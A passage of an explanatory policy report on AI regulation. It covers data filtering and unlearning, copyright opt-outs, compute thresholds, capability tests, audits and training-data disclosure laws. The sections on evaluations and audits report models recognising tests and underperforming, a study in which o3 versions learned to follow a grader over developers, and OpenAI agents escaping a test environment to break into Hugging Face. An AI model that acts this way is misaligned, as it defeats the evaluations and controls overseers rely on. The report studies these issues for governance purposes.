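The protein study gives much less reason to expect the effects of filtering to last. Training the filtered models on the missing viral families restored almost all of the lost performance, and for the largest model this took $47 to $79 of computing time. By the usual formula, that is less than 0.5% of the computation in the original training run. The cost rose with model size, but it started very low.

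Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost under $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps of training can run several thousand. They expect the real obstacle to be getting the text. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Viral protein sequences, however, are easy to get because they are in public databases. A filter's durability therefore depends heavily on whether the removed material is still easy to find.

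### Deleting something after training

Filtering has to happen before training, but a person may use the right to have their data erased years after a developer has built a model. Courts and regulators sometimes order deletion too. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training material without retraining the model from scratch.

Removing the influence of a text from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a spreadsheet, because that influence isn't stored in one place. Each batch of training text shifts the model's parameters slightly, and the size and direction of each shift depend on the parameter values left by earlier batches.

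Suppose a toy model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in its training data. If the data are 8, 4 and 6, the parameter moves to 4, stays at 4, and ends at 5. If the developer is then asked to delete the 8, subtracting the 4 it added gives 1, but a model trained without the 8 would have moved to 2 and ended at 4. The developer can get the right value by training again without the 8, but for a large language model that could mean repeating most of a very expensive run. Even if one record's effect is removed perfectly, the model can still learn the same information from other pages that repeat it.

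Practical methods are approximate. Some train the model further to make it perform badly on the unwanted material, and others disrupt its internal processing, as circuit breaking does. These methods can appear to work when a tester only asks the model questions. Training the model again afterwards is a harder test, because it should take much longer to relearn information that is truly absent than to recover information that is hidden.

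Unlearning has mostly failed that test. O'Brien and colleagues' review of earlier work found that existing methods withstood at most a few hundred steps of hostile training, and their own Wikipedia experiment restored the knowledge without any hostile data. Rathi and Radford report that their token filter was ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method. These tests mainly concern whole subjects, such as virology, so they don't show whether unlearning could satisfy one person's request for erasure. But they give regulators good reason to distrust a demonstration that shows only that the model has stopped giving the answer.

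More durable forms of unlearning involve training a new model or planning the deletion in advance. Rathi and Radford describe work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained a new model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The copy could match a model trained only on harmless data, but Lee and colleagues tried this only with models of up to 500 million parameters. Another method steers dangerous knowledge into a small group of parameters during training, so that the developer can remove them before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run then yields two models, and that the developer could give the complete one to trusted users.

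### Leaving out websites that opted out

Under copyright rules, whether a page stays in the training set depends on who owns it and the owner's instructions to crawlers, regardless of its subject.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by respecting these wishes. They call this the data compliance gap: the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and one trained only on permitted pages. Starting from a large collection of educational web pages, they removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, even if it had allowed crawling when the page was copied. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. (Whether commercial crawlers obey such files is a separate matter.)

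The experiment appears to have found no difference in general ability between the compliant and non-compliant models. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8 and the non-compliant one 42.5. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Without that test, the non-compliant model leads by 41.4 to 41.1.

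Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers from the training data, whether or not they had opted out, and the average was 42.6. One reason for this result is that other sites republish news articles. An opt-out in a robots.txt file covers only the publisher's own website, so those copies remain available for training. When the team applied the opt-outs, the share of documents containing a run of about 50 words that matched New York Times text therefore fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

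The results were different for medicine, where several large publishers had opted out and fewer substitutes seem to exist. The team took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the blocked medical pages. Adding those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. With a model that had much less training, adding them produced no gain on the biomedical questions and a tiny one on the other test, so the gap may be easier to see in models with more training.

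Leaving out opted-out sites also reduced copying slightly. The team gave each model the opening of 12,800 New York Times articles and compared its continuation with the original. The longest matching stretch was about 8% shorter on average for the compliant model, which also scored slightly lower on factual questions about the articles (27.5% against 28.9%). Model size mattered more than compliance. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the longest match was almost 60% longer for a model with 7 billion parameters than for one with half a billion. A company could therefore respect every opt-out and still sell a large model that reproduces more protected text than a small model trained on everything.

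Apertus shows that developers can work under these limits at a much larger scale. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released it in 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which puts it not far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the developers applied opt-outs retroactively to older copies of web pages and removed personal information and toxic text. They also used a training method that skips some tokens in each passage when measuring the model's errors, which makes it harder for the model to memorise long passages word for word. The model performed about as well as other fully open models. But nobody trained a second 70-billion-parameter Apertus without the restrictions, so the project shows that a compliant model of this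 size is feasible, but not how much better a non-compliant one would have been. Any reduction in copying also can't be attributed to the opt-outs alone, because the training method was designed to reduce it too.

### Selecting data by content and by legal status

The opt-out filter removed 8% of its collection and left general scores unchanged. The strong biology filter removed a nearly identical share, 8.4% of documents in its main phase, but reduced performance on the subject to chance. It targeted every document on the subject, including copies, regardless of who owned them, whereas the opt-outs removed pages from many subjects at once and left other accounts of the same facts in place. A rule about legal status starts to work like a rule about content only where the best sources on a subject opt out together, as in medicine.

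Opt-out rules that reduce copying can still be a success even if every test score stays the same, because newspapers usually object to the copying of their articles rather than to what the model knows. The small compliance gap also weakens the argument that respecting opt-outs would cripple AI development. It weakens publishers' bargaining position too, since a developer that can do without their articles has less reason to pay for them. Fan and colleagues caution that the gap could widen in larger models or as more owners opt out.

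### A test at full scale: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The language models in the paired experiments are very small by current standards. Those in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, under a quarter of the level above which the EU's guidelines presume a model is general-purpose and about 1/440 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A much more capable model might work out facts missing from its training data using what it learned about related subjects. The scaling trends so far suggest the opposite, but they only cover models of up to a few billion parameters.

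In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a comparison on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the world's strongest open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. No law required this, although Baptista (2026) notes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before. The proposal probably came too late to affect the training.

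Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Summarising the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that hacking ability had grown along with that post-training, although nobody was aiming for it. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

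The company then ran an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The released model succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5%. Kimi K3 had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

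Removing the data did change the model, which failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version. But the unfiltered version had gained 57.5 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. There are two likely reasons the reduction was so small. Moonshot started from a model that already had some hacking ability, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. And breaking into software relies on the same understanding of code as repairing it, so a developer that wants a model to program well can't filter out everything that helps it hack. The material needed to answer a question about a particular virus is much easier to isolate.

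Moonshot said it aimed only to keep its open weights from pushing the absolute frontier of hacking ability forward. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the released model's ability to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new networks, and that neither completed the hardest one. This is consistent with Moonshot's aim, because closed models had reached the same level months earlier, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach it. Moonshot would have complied with a law that only required developers to remove hacking material from their training data, yet the model it released could exploit four out of five flaws in the company's own test.

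## Do compute and test scores measure what the law cares about?

A law that regulated the finished model instead of its training data could have caught the hacking ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept, but it would have needed a way to measure that ability. Legislators want to know whether a model could help somebody do serious harm. Nobody can observe this directly before release, so rules about models use two proxies, the computation used in training and scores on tests. Relying on either one, regulators may flag a harmless model or pass a dangerous one, and the second mistake is usually much worse.

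### Why legislators chose training compute

Compute appeals to regulators mostly for practical reasons. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) explains that large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict who buys the chips, and anyone with the records can count the operations. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages, since a person can copy them onto a drive.

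A compute threshold also exempts most developers. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. A university laboratory can therefore be fairly sure that it's below the threshold without testing its models.

### How closely compute tracks ability

Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI tried to estimate it from benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions). To test the method, it held back some models whose compute it knew, fitted curves to the rest, and estimated the held-back models' compute from their scores alone. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

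| Model held back | Actual training FLOP | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The largest of these models used 38 times as much compute as the smallest, so a 2.2-fold error still leaves them in roughly the right order. The same error matters a lot near a legal threshold. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen were both below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations but scored like models above it.

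The conditions were also fairly favourable, because the models were of similar age. Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same computation, so Epoch AI had to leave less efficient models out of its curves. These gains also mean that models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. The group didn't try the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation before they answer.

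### Ability that the training total leaves out

Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem on one attempt in ten. In 30 independent attempts, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of solving the problem at least once, and a user who can run each program can find one that works. The extra attempts don't change the model's training compute. This method only works where the user can easily check the answers, as is the case in much of programming and hacking.

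Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds two other sources of ability that a training threshold misses. A company can connect a model to tools and long-term memory so that it works as an agent, and can compress abilities that once needed a data centre into a model small enough for a home computer. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one 10^24, the small one may fall below every threshold while owing much of its ability to the large model's training.

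Ansari concludes that "training compute determines capability" is now false for the most advanced models. That is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but compute could still be informative. The paper's example, in which heavy computation during use makes up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, is an illustration, not a measurement. Ansari still thinks compute thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

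### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. Only two had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. These were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gave a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the threshold.

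The figures for late 2026 are projections from spring 2025, and companies have released many models since then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts from 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and its growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026. Its central projection for models above 10^26 FLOP by that date is 24, with a range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on assumptions about investment. It includes only notable models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model.

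| Threshold | Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | Projected for the end of 2026 | Projected for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 33 | about 77 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 2 | 24 to 30 | 81 |

This growth is awkward for the EU, whose threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones. Ansari estimates that compute for leading models doubles every six months, a 64-fold increase over three years. The threshold hasn't changed since 2023. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher one. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens more models to cross it within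 months.

Raising the compute threshold would shorten the list but also exempt more of the efficient models that score higher than expected for their compute, so no single threshold fixes both problems.

### Who checks the declared figure

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company does the counting itself, and Ansari found that no government in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking such figures or finding out whether a company had left out a training run.

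Outside estimates are too rough to show whether a company near the compute threshold has crossed it. Even the records that Epoch AI marks as "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three. If a company declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an outsider estimates 1.5 × 10^25, both could be acting in good faith.

An inspector could do better with records that cloud companies already keep for billing, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records don't cover a developer that owns its data centre, and they are incomplete if a customer splits the work among several suppliers. Software can also identify AI training from patterns of power and network use. It was 95% accurate on ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to disguise the work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site, though they can't distinguish a language model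 from a climate simulation.

The most direct method would be a counter inside each chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to withstand tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful.

The declared figures still have some value in the meantime. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that breaks the rules, and a developer at 40 times the threshold could hardly claim to be under it. The figures are harder to rely on when a model is near the threshold or a company doesn't mention some of its training.

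### Using a threshold to choose whom to examine

People who defend compute thresholds usually accept most of this. They see a threshold as a way to decide where to look first, much as health services use age to decide whom to invite for bowel cancer screening. Age is easy to check, even though many people above the screening age don't have cancer and some below it do. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

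The defence is convincing about false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some tests and paperwork. But screening is only worthwhile if someone then examines the models it flags. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026. If the projection of 77 models is about right, that is about two models for each person, counting administrative staff. The defence is weaker for capable models below the threshold, which nobody examines unless the Commission notices them and uses its discretion to classify them on other grounds.

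### High biology scores and a laboratory trial

The examination usually includes a capability evaluation, but in biology a test score can be a poor measure of the danger that worries legislators. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Those results do not show that a beginner with such a model could do an expert's laboratory work.

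In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

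Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph.

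The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Experts and forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, but only nine people did across both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have had no effect or more than doubled the success rate, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely.

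For mid-2025 models, a high score on a written test did not mean that a beginner using the model could do the work. The trial doesn't show whether this holds for later models. Participants got GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model tested, about two weeks before the trial ended, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Many participants also used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. People with more practice or better tools might get more help from the same models. The trial also didn't include experts, who can recognise a wrong answer.

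Written tests can't easily show whether the gap has closed, because the models were already outscoring experts on them when the beginners were failing in the laboratory. Another trial could, but this one ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, and a company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait that long.

### High index scores and real work

The same problem appears in tests of ordinary office work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had given these two and four other models tasks from its own staff's work, and that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

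An October round with 11 tasks had gone much the same way. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65%. They explain that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train for them. Averaging also hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

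Epoch AI's tasks come from one organisation's work, so the results may not hold elsewhere. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can hack has to test hacking directly, because a model can rank first overall and be weak at a particular skill, or rank low overall and be strong at it.

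Some of the test questions are also bad. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in autumn 2026 and could verify only one. Epoch AI judged three to be flawed and could not judge the other four because too little information about them was public.

### Fragile answers and models that recognise a test

Safeguards are also hard to test because a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which trivial changes of wording moved leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. The paper also criticizes AI laws for never specifying how much risk is acceptable. Aviation rules, by contrast, allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours.

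Levy and Perl propose that an authority set a maximum failure rate and that developers prove statistically that they meet it. This could require a very large number of tests. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly sampled dangerous requests, its real failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at the usual 95% confidence). Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million refusals in a row. Criminals also don't choose their wording at random but keep trying until something works, and the tools that Levy and Perl describe cover accidental errors, not deliberate attacks.

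A model can also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar style of question, and behave differently. It might act more safely than it would with real users, or do worse than it could on a test of a dangerous ability.

In reinforcement learning, a grader decides which answers earn a reward. If the grader's preferences differ from what the developer wanted, the model may learn to satisfy the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more often. That run had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't establish how often a released model would do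 this, but it gives a reason to doubt that a model that behaves well when graded will also behave well when it isn't.

### When a rough test is good enough

Supporters of capability evaluations can reply that a test doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, because a bad result need only lead to more caution. In an invented example, 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a rough test flags nine of them along with 57 harmless ones. Banning all 66 flagged models would be foolish because most are harmless, but it would be reasonable to add safeguards to them or pay for a better study. Among the models that pass, only one in 134 is dangerous, compared with one in 20 before the test.

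Biology benchmarks seem to fit this defence. If they overstate what a beginner can do, they cause unnecessary caution, which is wasteful but not disastrous.

But the defence depends on the test catching most of the dangerous models. If some of them detect that they are being tested and underperform, so that the test flags only four of the ten, then one in 23 of the models that pass is dangerous. The developer has learned almost nothing, and may be less careful than it would have been without a test. Missed dangerous models are therefore a much stronger objection to these tests than false alarms. They are also harder to study, because nobody knows which models should have failed.

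### How much an auditor needs to see

Outside auditors could look for such misses if companies let them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how audit quality depends on how much of the model's internal processing the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how large a program the auditor uses to analyse the results. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and tested them with many combinations of these three resources.

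For detecting manipulation and lies, they scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Audit task | Effect of more queries | Effect of seeing inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect that a developer has substituted the answer to a different question | Little gain beyond about 100 per model | Necessary: without it, auditors only guess |
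| Detect that a language model is lying | Adds 0.17 without inside access, 0.06 with it | Adds 0.13, nearly all from one layer |

The first result makes sense because anyone who collects enough of a model's outputs can measure a gap between two groups. An auditor checking a hiring program for discrimination may therefore need little more than permission to run it many times. But an auditor who sees only a yes or a no cannot tell when the answer to another question has been substituted, however many questions the auditor asks. In this experiment, seeing even the model's raw numerical score helped detect substituted answers, and seeing its inner layers helped more.

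For lie detection, companies and auditors have some room to negotiate, because a company that refuses to open its model could partly make up for it by providing more data. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the inner layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to the last layer. But even with the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. In some cases, extra access or data made them worse. Goyal and colleagues used small artificial classifiers for the first two tasks, and better auditing methods may exist, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real inspection.

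Real inspections have had much less access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could look into seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report. They were not allowed to query the main model involved, so they couldn't make up for their limited access by running more tests. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because its definition of a critical safety incident covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and leaves out what a model does during an evaluation.

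## Training-data summaries and what compliance staff report

Most outsiders can see only what a company publishes, without even the limited access that OpenAI gave its investigators. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act both require a public summary of training data, and enough companies have now posted one to compare the summaries with what the laws were meant to achieve.

### What AB 2013 asks for and what companies posted

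AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). These include the sources or owners of the data sets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them and whether it paid for them. The developer must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted or personal material and whether it used synthetic data.

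The statute doesn't define "high-level". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of the bill asked for "a description" of the data, and that legislators weakened the wording after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets. Later changes let developers give the number of data points as a range.

Shen and colleagues compared the documents that three large developers posted. OpenAI's is short and lists broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners and information from users. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini, but it acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic's document is the most detailed. It tries to cover every topic in the law and gives some information on how the company acquired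 and processed its data. Shen and colleagues think none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the first deadline. It argues that its choice of data is a trade secret, which the state would be taking without compensation. It also argues that the law forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and is too vague. Despite the lawsuit, xAI has posted a summary, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

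On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the main constitutional questions will stay open whoever wins.

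The ruling could still affect other laws. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects companies to raise similar arguments against the safety disclosures in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit may also accept some disclosure requirements and reject others. In a case about California's climate laws, it let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations but temporarily blocked required reporting of indirect emissions (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*).

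Sokhansanj points out that the trade-secret claim depends on how much detail AB 2013 requires. If California accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that it has to reveal anything valuable. That would help the state's case, but a summary too general to help a competitor is probably also too general to tell an illustrator whether Grok trained on a particular drawing.

### EU summaries before and after enforcement

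The EU gives developers less room to decide what to include, because the European Commission has published a six-page template. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers that take data from the web must list the websites that supplied the most data. New models have needed a summary since August 2025, a year before enforcement began, and models that were already on the market have until August 2027.

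Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then searched more widely and found four summaries from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft file that resembled the template but did not have its title.

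They graded the five documents on 242 measures, each checking one item. For example, the template asks for the provider's name and contact details, which count as two measures. An evaluator scored each item as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and important items counted for more. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score reflects how easily readers can find and understand the information.

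| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In its file, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information. Bria's high score is less impressive because Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail. The scores also depend on weights the team chose itself, which neither developers nor rights holders have tested. They rate the document, so a developer that left out an embarrassing data set might still get a high score.

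Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an update by the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, reported 39 on 7 August. A later tally on the group's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries, 64 of them graded by the group. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one, including 14 from Google. That list is preliminary, partly because it is not always clear when two versions of a model need separate summaries.

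| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The threat of enforcement is the most likely reason for the increase. Large developers already had the same duty in January, when they had published nothing, but by August the Commission could fine them. Some of the growth must also come from new models and better searching. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its later tally also includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

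The content improved much less. In August, no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher could not check whether that version contained its pages. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, and website owners need that information to block them. Some statements were so hedged that they committed the company to nothing. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content.

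### Three gaps between disclosure and change

Shen and colleagues identify three reasons why a disclosure law may achieve little, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

The specification gap is a mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether a data set contains any copyrighted material. For a model trained on a large part of the web, the answer is almost certainly yes, which doesn't help a novelist who wants to know whether one novel was used. The novelist needs a way to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data, which Shen and colleagues call membership access and no current law requires. Checking whether the data represent the public fairly would take a large random sample or the full data set. Even that would not show whether the model is biased, because a developer can correct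 for unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight in training.

The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks whether companies publish the required disclosures or whether those disclosures are true. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty of its own. California would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can't collect those penalties, and they must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. The EU, by contrast, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Companies also have a reason to be vague, because one that admits to using pirated books could face a copyright suit worth far more than the penalty for a poor summary.

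Training-data summaries are hard to verify, even for a willing regulator. A model can learn from a book without repeating it, so its failure to quote the book doesn't prove that the developer left the book out of the training data. A model can also complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, so a matching quotation isn't conclusive either. A regulator would often need to check the training data directly.

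Shen and colleagues treat food labels as a warning for AI transparency, though campaigners often cite them as a model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes do the checking instead. In 2014, the juice company POM Wonderful won a Supreme Court ruling that let it sue Coca-Cola over the label of a pomegranate drink. AI developers have a similar motive to expose each other, but they can't buy and test a rival's training data the way a juice company can test a rival's juice.

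Even a detailed and accurate summary helps consumers only if they understand it and have a better product to switch to. American home buyers face so many loan disclosures (Shen and colleagues count 50 forms) that the information does little to protect them from predatory lenders. With AI, there may be no better product to switch to, since most leading developers train on as much of the web as they can get.

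Companies can also comply with disclosure rules in ways that defeat the purpose. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies are less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted and personal material similarly protects the company whatever the data contain, but readers learn almost nothing from it about any particular model.

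### How a summary could work indirectly

California defends AB 2013 mainly as help for consumers. Its attorney general told the appeals court that the information will help people choose between models (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The impact gap seriously weakens that argument. A better defence is that a few expert readers, such as journalists, researchers, regulators and lawyers, could use the summaries on everyone else's behalf. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for such intermediaries.

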